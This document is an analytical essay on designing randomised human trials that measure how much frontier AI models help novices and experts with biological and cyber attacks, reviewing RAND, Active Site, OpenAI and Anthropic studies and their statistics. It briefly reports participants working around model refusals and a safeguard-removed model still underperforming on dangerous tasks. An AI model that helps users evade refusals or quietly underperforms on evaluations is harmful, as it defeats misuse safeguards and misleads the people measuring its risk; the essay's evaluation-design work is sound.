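The result of a human trial depends on choices its designers make before it starts, whether the trial is used to decide on safeguards or only to check cheaper tests. The same model can seem to help people a great deal or not at all, depending on who takes part, what the comparison group may use and how much time everyone gets. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running one. Seven of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed tested for worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little information about how developers run their own trials.

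Paskov and colleagues sort the problems by three kinds of validity used in social science. Internal validity is whether the model caused the difference between the groups in this trial. It is weakened if people in the comparison group secretly use a chatbot. Construct validity is whether the parts of the trial match the ideas they stand for, such as whether a written plan fairly measures the ability to carry out an attack. External validity is whether the result holds for other people, places and times.

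A randomised quiz under controlled conditions can show convincingly that a model raised participants' scores while revealing little about how much it would help terrorists. Letting participants work at home for two months is more realistic but gives them more opportunity to break the rules.

### Two contrasting trials

RAND has run two trials with very different designs. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a trial in which small teams planned attacks using models from the summer of 2023. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one run for the UK's AI Security Institute from September 2025 to January 2026.

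| | Planning exercise | Cyber trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 teams of three researchers, playing malicious groups | 157 people, some novices and some with technical skills |
| Comparison group | Four teams with only the internet | Half the participants, without AI |
| Time | Up to 80 hours each, over seven weeks | Eight hours |
| Task | Write an attack plan for one of four scenarios | Complete three practice attacks from start to finish |
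| Measure | Eight experts' scores, from 1 to 9 | Completion of each attack and of its stages |

In the planning exercise, teams with a model scored 3.30 on average and teams without one scored 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No plan was good enough to count as "satisfactory". Twelve teams are too few to rule out an increase in risk, and Mouton and colleagues wrote in the RAND report that their results could not disprove the risk. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, nevertheless quotes RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by such groups.

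The cyber trial also found mostly non-significant uplift in completing whole attacks. On the easiest attack, the uplift was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

RAND then tested newer models on the same challenges without human participants. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with simple instructions that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

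### Whom to recruit

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and skills differ from an attacker's. Cost can also rule out suitable participants. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed had used law students to study AI in legal work because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

Participants should be as skilled as the people the threshold describes. If it describes someone with an undergraduate science degree, the obvious choice is people with such degrees and no relevant experience. Anthropic's April trial of known-weapon skills instead used biologists with PhD-level training. This seems cautious in one respect, because they should succeed more often than the people the threshold describes, but they may also gain less from the model, as technical participants seem to have done in the cyber trial. Overqualified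 participants could therefore make the AI group's success rate too high and the uplift too low.

The evidence that beginners gain more is still weak, and Aguirre and colleagues call it limited. Several of the experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic also thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that people are worse at noticing a model's errors outside their own field, which could make the model seem more helpful there than it is.

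Differences between people can also outweigh the effect of the model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams to one scenario, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third knew language models very well but lacked biological and operational experience. It scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams, apparently because its members read the scientific literature carefully and not because of the model. A designer can limit this problem by testing people's skills first, then dividing novices and experienced people separately among the groups so that each group gets the same mix.

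Trials should report their best participants' results as well as the average, because policy decisions often depend on rare behaviour, as Paskov and colleagues point out, and a single successful attacker may be enough for a catastrophe. Paying participants for success would bring their motivation closer to an attacker's, but it would also give the comparison group a reason to cheat.

### What the comparison group may use

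"Internet only" is no longer a clear rule for the comparison group, because search engines now answer questions with AI and many people's ordinary software includes an AI model. One interviewee observed that programmers had autocomplete long before AI assistants, so uplift is always relative to some earlier tool.

Which tools the comparison group may use should depend on what the trigger is meant to measure. If the group has no AI, the trial measures everything that language models add. Allowing ordinary search, including its AI answers, limits the measurement to what the new model adds to the tools people already have.

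If the comparison group uses the latest public model, the trial measures only the risk added by one more release and can miss risk that accumulates over several. Suppose each of five successive models adds 4 percentage points to the success rate. No trial against the previous model will show more than 4 points of uplift, yet the fifth model gives 20 points over having no AI. Interviewees proposed standard comparison groups for common settings, so that different trials would share a baseline. For a trigger, it is probably best to include a group without AI every time, and to add a group with current tools if the budget allows.

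Keeping the comparison group from using AI is difficult. One interviewee noted that patients in a drug trial who don't get the drug probably can't obtain it elsewhere, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. If the true success rates are 10% without AI and 30% with it, and a fifth of the comparison group uses AI anyway, that group will succeed 14% of the time. The measured uplift will then be 16 percentage points instead of 20.

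Interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites and monitoring what people use. They also suggested offering an amnesty at the end to anyone who admits to cheating, and keeping the groups apart so that the AI group can't pass on what it has learned.

Some researchers would exclude comparison-group participants who cheated, but these may have been the most determined participants or the ones who were most stuck. Without them, the comparison group no longer matches the AI group, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Researchers should first report the result with everyone counted in their assigned group, then show how much it changes when those who cheated are excluded.

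### Choosing the task

A proxy task should be difficult for the same reasons as the dangerous one. It can't cover every route to an attack, because a study that tried to would never finish. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on the chosen route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

In biology, the main choice is whether to test participants on written work or in a laboratory. RAND's exercise tested only planning, and Mouton and colleagues expected carrying out a plan to be harder still. Brent and McKelvey (2025), also at RAND, doubt that hands-on skill is such an obstacle. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue that safety assessments may give false reassurance when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. If they are right,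 a good written protocol is more alarming than developers have assumed. However, one man's success in chemistry is weak evidence of how often beginners would succeed in biology, which only laboratory trials can measure.

The difficulty of the tasks has to suit the participants. The harder cyber challenges revealed little about uplift because almost everyone failed them, while the tasks in Anthropic's small laboratory pilot were too easy. A trial run with a few people from each group would reveal either problem before the main trial. One interviewee also suggested testing the tasks on AI agents, which are cheap to run and good at exposing loopholes and badly designed steps.

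Scoring each stage separately gives some information even when nobody finishes. Novices in the cyber trial gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. A completion score alone would have missed this. But stage scores can't replace measuring the final outcome, since people who get started more easily may still all get stuck at the same later step.

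Interviewees also wanted shared libraries of tasks, so that each team would not have to design its own. One proposed asking subject experts and decision-makers beforehand how good a proxy each task is and what they would conclude from each possible result. A developer would then find it harder to dismiss a task as unrealistic after an unwelcome result.

### How long to allow

A time limit can create uplift or hide it. If a task takes everyone 12 hours without a model and six with one, an eight-hour limit gives an uplift of 100 percentage points in success rate, and a 16-hour limit gives none. On a task that takes people a long time to learn, a short limit could hide the benefit of a useful model.

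Time limits in public trials have varied widely. The cyber trial allowed eight hours, Anthropic's protocol trial allowed 16, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study on Scale Labs' website, allowed up to 13 for the longest tasks. All three are much shorter than the six months in Karnofsky's profile of an attacker. Active Site's eight-week trial comes closer, but a longer trial gives participants more time to cheat or drop out, and the developer more time to change the model.

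Recording when each participant completes each stage would let researchers report the uplift at several time limits, up to the longest allowed. This is better than comparing only the times of people who finish. In the cyber trial, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, although these results were not statistically significant. Such figures leave out everyone who failed, so if AI enables some slow people to finish, their times raise the AI group's average and make the model look less helpful than it was.

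### Skill today and after years of practice

People vary widely in how well they use AI. One interviewee expected little uplift in someone who had never used it, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. A trial of people new to the tool measures how much the model helps them now. Another interviewee complained that studies often confuse this with what people could do with the same model in a few years, once they are much better at using AI, which is what safety decisions usually depend on.

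A trigger usually concerns the later date because safeguards have to work for as long as people can use the model. Users may discover much better ways of working with the model in that time, so a finding of no uplift in the first month doesn't cover the whole period.

Beginners seem to leave much of a model's ability unused. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet, but the models often did better alone than with the beginners.

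Paskov and colleagues collected remedies that include measuring people's AI skills before recruiting them, spreading skilled users evenly between the groups, and giving everyone introductory training. These make the groups comparable and help readers see which users the result describes. But they mostly improve the estimate of what people can do with AI today. A short course can't reproduce years of practice, and nobody yet knows what the best users will have worked out after those years.

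Designers can better estimate how much a model helps experienced users by randomly choosing half of the AI group to receive much more training. In an invented example, 10% of people succeed without AI, 15% with the model and a short introduction, and 30% with the model and 40 hours' practice on similar harmless tasks. The estimated uplift would be 5 percentage points with the short introduction. With the longer training it would be 20, provided that the comparison group also got 40 hours' practice with its own tools. The trigger should depend on the longer-trained group's result, though 20 points may still underestimate the uplift from a model that people will use for years.

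Another option is to include people skilled at using language models, as Anthropic did in its crop-disease exercise. This probably shows more of what a model can offer than leaving a biologist alone with it. However, RAND's team of language-model experts scored high, but their jailbreaking skills apparently didn't contribute to the score. The models of 2023 may have had little help to give, however skilled the user.

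Better tools can also replace years of practice. The people in the cyber trial used chatbots, so they had to understand the advice and act on it. A few months later, Claude Code did the work itself. Sperisen and colleagues changed both the models and the way of using them, so we can't tell from their result how much the chat format had held people back. Still, a trial should give people the most capable tools a determined user could get, and an ordinary chat window may no longer be enough.

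### Safeguards on or off

Half the cyber trial's participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The 18-point uplift for novices is therefore for models with safeguards. They might have helped more without safeguards, but the trial can't show how much.

RAND's planning exercise had the same problem. One of its two models refused many detailed questions, and the teams using it went back to searching the internet. The other discussed attacks more readily, but the teams using it scored lower, possibly because they spent time checking its answers or missed its mistakes. Averaging the results for both models mixes these effects, so the null result can't show whether the models lacked the knowledge or refused to provide it.

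Refusals mattered less in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* than in the cyber trial, with 89.6% of participants reporting little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Different tasks and models may explain the difference, which is a good reason for a trial to measure the effect of safeguards instead of assuming it.

A trial can test the model both with and without safeguards, as Anthropic's Claude 3 trial did. The version with safeguards represents the product, and the version without them represents stolen weights. If participants succeeded 10% of the time without AI, 15% with the safeguarded model and 40% with the unsafeguarded one, the model without safeguards would provide 30 percentage points of uplift, and the safeguards would remove 25 of them.

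Removing safeguards doesn't always work completely. The version of Claude Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic used for such tests still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic thinks some of the model's faults, such as overstating what a design can achieve, may also be worse in that version.

### Scoring without knowing who had the model

Participants know whether they are using a chatbot, unlike patients in a drug trial, who don't know whether they got the placebo. People who expect AI to help may try harder, and those without it may give up sooner. Paskov and colleagues note that these effects are a problem if the trial aims to isolate the model's ability, but could be part of a realistic result if attackers have the same expectations.

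Scorers don't need to know which participants had the model. Hong and colleagues report that Active Site kept this information from its investigators and registered its design in advance. Blinding is easiest when the outcome is physical or a computer can check it, as with a completed cyber challenge. Scorers may be able to tell from a written plan's style whether AI was used, so organisers could have all participants fill in the same template. They could then ask the scorers to guess which plans came from the AI group. If the scorers guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

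Some scoring questions prevent graders from being blinded to which participants used the model. In April, Anthropic asked graders whether the model had substantially helped a participant produce a catastrophic scenario, so they had to know that the participant had used it. Graders who score only the quality of the plan can remain blind, and the uplift is then the difference in scores between the groups.

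The formula for combining scores also affects the result. RAND's experts scored each plan for biological and operational feasibility, and Mouton and colleagues took the geometric mean, the square root of the two scores multiplied together. One team with a model scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it 2.37 overall. An ordinary average would have been 2.88, overstating the quality of a plan with such weak biology. Anthropic's protocol trial addressed this problem more directly by combining a 96-point rubric with its 18 critical failures, so that many good details could not make up for one error that would ruin the plan.

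Every plan should also go through the same scoring process. RAND's experts scored the plans separately, then met to discuss them, with the lowest and highest scorers explaining their reasons first. The discussion lowered the average score by more than half a point. The top team, with 5.24, had finished late, so only four experts scored its plan and they did not meet to discuss it. A typical reduction would have dropped the team out of first place, below another team that scored 5.11.

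### Ethics review and sensitive findings

An ethics board has to consider what participants might learn as well as what might happen to them. A harmless proxy task reduces the danger of teaching people to make a weapon. RAND's exercise carried more of this risk because its teams planned attacks on paper. RAND had them work on a protected network and did not name the models in its report. It published edited extracts from some of the models' worst answers after judging that the information was already available online.

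Secrecy about methods can make a result almost impossible to interpret. One interviewee complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or did intensive planning. Such details wouldn't help an attacker, so a public report can safely give the number and background of the participants, the time limit, the tools each group had, the state of the safeguards and the scoring rules, even if the task itself has to stay secret.

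Interviewees suggested handling the more sensitive details through advisory boards of scientists and security specialists, and through fuller reports for readers with approved access. Researchers who depend on a developer for the model should settle their right to publish before the trial starts. A contract can guarantee that right, but only if the researchers have enough bargaining power to get one. The interviewees' teams did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies because of commercial or security concerns.

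### Why teams of experts are harder to test

Trials for thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns new weapons, need expert teams that Righetti considers hard to recruit. Even the PhD-level biologists in Anthropic's small trials were not the specialists whose knowledge the threshold describes. The few people qualified to take part are also the ones qualified to grade, and in a small field graders may recognise participants' work.

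Experts may also do well enough without AI to leave little room for uplift. Anthropic's red-teamers could consistently devise largely feasible catastrophic scenarios, so the company relies mainly on their opinion of how much the model helped. They rate that help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple search, to 4, for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Anthropic would take it as a meaningful sign of plausible CB-2 capability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave Mythos Preview a 4, but none did. The ratings are cheap to collect, but each expert has to imagine how the work would have gone without the model, which a comparison group would show directly.

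Graders can check a protocol for a known procedure against what has worked before, but for original research they have to predict whether a new design would work, and building it to find out could be slow and dangerous. A harmless problem that requires similar skills, such as Anthropic's imaginary crop disease, avoids the danger, but graders still have to judge an untested idea.

The CB-2 threshold depends on whether a model can replace scarce specialists, so the most direct test would compare generalists who have the model with specialists who don't. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise did not allow this comparison because every team had the model. Adding a group of specialists without the model would be difficult because few people have the expertise the threshold covers.

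## Whether a trial of affordable size can give a clear answer

Beginners are much easier to recruit than specialists, so trials of beginners are the easiest to make large. Active Site recruited 153 beginners for its laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. When Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, it was the largest and longest trial of its kind. It was also unusually careful, but its main result is consistent both with AI having cut beginners' chance of success to a quarter and with AI having more than doubled it.

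### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The participants came from the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates, and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory work. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the comparison group. Between June 26 and August 22, Active Site held 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours in total), and participants attended 37 on average.

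Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions. They had to work out a method, choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones, and try again when something failed. The comparison group could use search engines, online textbooks, YouTube and other websites, but Active Site blocked chatbots, AI summaries in search results, email and messaging. The AI group could use the same websites plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Four people in the comparison group later reported occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

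Participants were given five harmless tasks, starting with a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The last task was measuring an amount of genetic material. Together the tasks model making a virus from its genetic sequence, but Active Site kept them unconnected so that nobody carried out the whole process. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, because failing any one of them would stop the real process.

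The scorers did not know which group a sample came from. Two coordinators who took no part in scoring collected the samples and mixed them before handing them over. Active Site registered its main comparison before the trial began, and its full analysis plan during the trial but before unblinding, when the analysts learned who had been in which group. It changed some rules, including the pass mark for virus production, which it lowered after the trial because it had given participants too little material to reach the original one. It made this change before unblinding, so nobody could have picked the new mark to favour one group.

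### What the trial found

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the comparison group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This interval is roughly the range of true ratios that are plausible given the data.

| Outcome | AI group | Comparison group | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
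| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

The best evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive. The difference between the AI group and the comparison group narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the comparison group succeeded, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts.

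Active Site listed all of these comparisons in its plan except the count of attempts, but it tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them, four independent tests would still have a 19% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. The cell culture finding is probably real, but its several measures come from the same people doing the same task, so they don't confirm one another as separate trials would.

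The models were least useful for DNA assembly. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the comparison group but got them right no more often, because the models often proposed wrong designs and materials. Joe Torres of Active Site said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later read the transcripts and also found frequent wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Participants seem to have noticed, since the AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth. Over the same period, the comparison group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

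### Partial progress and pooled results

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so Hong and colleagues also looked at how far everyone else got. They had registered one intermediate milestone for each task. The AI group did better in every task except virus production, where the groups were almost level, but none of the differences was significant. The milestones also came late in each task, so they couldn't distinguish someone who made good early progress from someone who never started.

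Another problem is that the virus production milestone was meant to be easier than the task, but in the AI group only 13% of people reached it, while 18% passed the task.

A finer, exploratory analysis divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate at every step except the final step of DNA assembly. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This suggests that AI gets people started, as it seems to have done in RAND's cyber trial.

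The statistical model behind the 81% to 96% figures assumes that AI improves a person's odds by the same factor at every step. In DNA assembly, the AI group was ahead until the end and then fell behind. If the last step stops amateurs from making a weapon, an average over all the steps will overstate the danger. The average could also understate the danger, because people who were further along when the trial ended might have finished with more time.

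After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. It allowed for differences in skill between participants and assumed that AI's effects on different tasks were related, so the many successes in cell culture informed the estimates for tasks where few succeeded. The model estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and a 1.32-fold improvement on the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35).

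The core sequence therefore has two estimates, 0.79 and 1.32. The second is higher because it draws on tasks where the AI group did better. Its credibility depends on how well the models' help with keeping cells alive predicts their help with assembling DNA, and judging by the transcripts, they seem to have been much better at the first. Active Site's public summary gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 just after the 5% and 7% completion rates, so a reader could easily mistake it for the range of the planned comparison, which is considerably wider.

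### Why so few people finished

The organisers had expected 18.8% of the comparison group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. They reached these figures by simulating success on each task, using what they had learned from pilots.

| Task | Expected without AI | Actual without AI | Expected with AI | Actual with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
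| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |

The estimate for cell culture without AI was almost exactly right, but the other two tasks were far harder than expected. These errors multiply when estimating how many people will complete the sequence, because each person has to pass all three tasks. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others, only about 1% of the comparison group would have completed the sequence. In fact, 6.6% did, so a few able or persistent people must have succeeded at one task after another.

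The main result therefore depended on very few participants. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8% and the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and about a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

### How many people a clear answer needs

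The number of participants needed depends on the success rates in both groups. A standard approximation for comparing two proportions is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The value of z₁ depends on how strict the test is. It is 1.645 for a one-sided test for improvement at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 if AI has no effect. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting the effect, and is 1.282 for 90% power. The first factor is therefore (1.645 + 1.282)², or about 8.56.

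With the organisers' expected rates, the term in square brackets is 0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596 = 0.393. Dividing by the squared difference between the rates, 0.216², gives 8.43, and multiplying by 8.56 gives 72 people per group. Active Site calculated about 75, so 153 participants would have been enough if the expected rates had been right.

If success rises from 6.6% to 13.2%, the ratio is about the same as the organisers expected, but the difference is only 6.6 points. This makes the bottom of the fraction less than a tenth as large, while the top falls by only a little over half, so the number needed rises to about 350 per group. The figures below are approximations from the formula, not Active Site's own, and an exact test for rare outcomes would need somewhat more people.

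| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Rise in points | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | 21.6 | about 75 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2 | 6.6 | about 350 |
| 6.6% | 21.6% | 3.3 | 15 | about 90 |
| 6.6% | 33% | 5 | 26.4 | about 35 |
| 30% | 60% | 2 | 30 | about 45 |
| 1% | 2% | 2 | 1 | about 2,500 |

A trial of roughly Active Site's size can therefore detect a 15-point rise or a fivefold uplift from a baseline of 6.6%. Detecting a doubling from that baseline would take 700 people and cost nearly $9 million at Active Site's cost per participant. A large developer could afford that once, but it would also need more than four times the laboratory space, or four times as long. No laboratory trial that anyone is likely to run could detect a doubling from 1% to 2%.

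Easier tasks or more time would raise the success rate, so a doubling could be detected with fewer participants, as the row starting at 30% shows. However, the task would resemble the dangerous one less closely. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots and longer trials. Organisers could also check the overall success rate partway through, without splitting it by group, and recruit more people if it is low. Active Site had assigned everyone to groups in a single batch at the start, so later recruits would have had less time or needed an extended trial.

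A trial in which nobody succeeds is also less reassuring when success is rare. If none of 77 people completes a task, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* develops this point by comparing the probability of a clean result if the system is safe with the probability if it is dangerous.

Suppose beginners succeed 1% of the time with a safe model and 2% of the time with a dangerous one. No successes among 77 beginners would then be 2.2 times as likely with the safe model, which is weak but useful evidence. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, the same result is only 1.08 times as likely with the safe model, so the developer learns almost nothing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that a single success would still be informative in the second case, because it would be nearly twice as likely with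 the dangerous model.

### OpenAI's trial of 2024

OpenAI had run into the same problem two years earlier. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students spent up to five hours answering written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The experts with GPT-4 got a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students with GPT-4 got the ordinary one.

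Graders who didn't know who had used the model marked each answer out of 10. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. Experts may have gained more partly because they used a different version of the model, since some students spent considerable time trying to get round refusals.

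The finding of no significance depended on a statistical correction. The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is to find a difference by chance, so the Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each one has to meet a threshold of 0.5%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction.

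Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this was the wrong correction, because it is meant for researchers who test many unrelated ideas and report whichever happens to work. He said OpenAI had one obvious question from the beginning, whether the model made people more accurate, and could have answered it with one test. He also objected that groups of 25 were very small.

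He is right about the correction, which is a particular problem in a small trial. By the formula above, correcting for ten comparisons raises the number of people needed by about 74%. Even without the correction, a trial with 25 people in each group has a 90% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is usually considered large. OpenAI said its trial could detect only very large effects.

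Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. OpenAI had counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, a threshold he called arbitrary. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached it with GPT-4 than without, and he compared this to five coin flips all landing heads, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few unusually good experts in the GPT-4 group could have produced this pattern. He also pointed to a task on which four of 25 experts reached the threshold with GPT-4 and only one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, an exact test gives a 17% chance of a gap at least that large in its favour.

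Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting results with and without the correction, along with effect sizes and intervals. That would have made it much harder for readers to mistake "not significant after correction" for "no effect". A developer can avoid most of the problem by naming one main outcome in advance, as Active Site did.

OpenAI kept the trial small both because of its cost and to limit how many people learned about creating biological threats. Every repetition would expose a new group to that information. Harmless laboratory tasks like Active Site's largely avoid this problem, so they are better suited to trials with hundreds of participants.

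### Two rules and opposite verdicts

OpenAI had hoped its trial would work as a tripwire. The company concluded, as Vaccaro and colleagues later did, that ordinary significance tests guard too much against false alarms and too little against missed dangers. The same data can support opposite decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof and whether they must show that the model is dangerous or that it is safe.

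A developer could add safeguards if a trial proves that the model provides uplift, or add them unless the trial excludes a large uplift. Under the first rule, Active Site's result gives no reason to act, because the AI group did slightly worse. Under the second, the developer must define "large". If it means a doubling, the rule requires safeguards, because the result's interval extends to 2.62.

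| What counts as large uplift | Act if uplift is proven | Act unless large uplift is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | No action | Act |
| Fivefold | No action | No action |
| 15 percentage points | No action | No action |

With about 76 people per group and a 6.6% success rate without AI, either rule will often lead to the wrong decision. By the same approximation as before, a developer that acts only on proof would have about a 60% chance of missing a model that doubles the success rate. A developer that acts unless the trial rules out a 6.6-point rise would have about a 50% chance of adding safeguards for a model that gives no help. A trial would need about 240 people per group to have a 90% chance of clearing such a model.

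These rules also give developers different incentives. If a developer must add safeguards only when a trial proves uplift, it benefits from running a small trial, because small trials rarely prove anything. If it must add safeguards unless a trial rules out uplift, a small trial will usually leave them required, so the developer has a reason to pay for a larger one. This is a strong argument for the second rule when the developer runs or funds the trial itself.

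The second rule also resembles Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025 for the same reason.

The main objection to the second rule is that it causes false alarms. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a model of uplift to build a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit. If half of harmless models fail a test, staff will soon stop taking failures seriously. The second rule is therefore better for triggering cheap filters than long release delays.

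### Setting the threshold before the trial

Once a result is known, people can choose the threshold that gives the verdict they want. An opponent of safeguards could say that only a fivefold uplift matters, and a supporter could say that a doubling does, without either misreporting Active Site's interval. OpenAI ended its 2024 paper by asking how to set such thresholds in advance, and in his METR post Righetti recommends doing so.

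Forecasts are one way to connect a trial result to actual danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants predicted that if a future repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. This number is very rough because it rests on opinions about an event with few precedents. But if a doubling of that risk is unacceptable, the threshold should be well below fivefold. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect a trial should be designed to detect. From a baseline of 6.6%, detecting it would take only about 45 people per group even at the 95% power they recommend, but a trial of that size could easily miss a threefold uplift.

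The developer also has to choose whether to state the threshold as a ratio or in percentage points. Righetti's example of a larger uplift, 15 points, would raise the success rate to about 3.3 times Active Site's baseline. If only 1% of people succeed without AI, the same ratio adds 2.3 points, while a 15-point rise would multiply the success rate by 16. A threshold in points is easier to test when success is rare, because the trial doesn't have to measure a very low baseline precisely. But real attackers would probably succeed less often than volunteers in a fully equipped laboratory, so a model could multiply their chances several times while adding only a few points.

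Ratios also have a ceiling, as in Anthropic's Opus 4 trial. In Active Site's warm-up task, 78% of the comparison group passed, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.28 even if everyone using a model had passed. The pooled estimate averages this task with harder ones, which lowers the overall ratio.

A threshold can also apply to the AI group's success rate alone, as Karnofsky's 10% does. The observed rate of 5.2% is below that, but its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 13%, so the true rate could be above or below the threshold. The organisers' harmless tasks also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together, all of which an attacker would have to do.

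Finally, a threshold in percentage points can clear a dangerous model if the task is too hard. If nobody in either group had completed the core sequence, the 95% interval for the difference would have run from about −5 to 5 points. That excludes a 15-point rise, so an impossible task would clear every model. A developer could guard against this by adding a third group of beginners advised by a human expert, as in Karnofsky's proposed experiment, and by agreeing beforehand that the trial can clear a model only if enough of that group succeeds.

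## Whether a trial can be repeated and its result carried to newer models

Even a trial with a clear result establishes that result only for the models its participants used. Participants in Active Site's trial used models from the summer of 2025, and all three developers of those models have since released stronger ones. People who want to follow up on such a trial may have any of three aims. They may want to confirm the result by repeating the trial with the same models and new participants. They may want to test a new model by repeating the trial with that model instead. Or they may hope to infer from the old trial how a new model would do, without running another trial.

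Active Site says it is committed to "repeating and refining" its method. Both are worth doing, but every refinement makes it harder to compare the new result with the old one.

### Running the same trial again

An exact repeat would show how much of the first result was luck. By the approximation used earlier, a trial of 153 people has about a 40% chance of detecting a doubling of Active Site's 6.6% baseline. Pooling it with an identical second trial would raise the chance to about 62%. That is a modest gain for another $1.9 million, especially since the models tested are already out of date.

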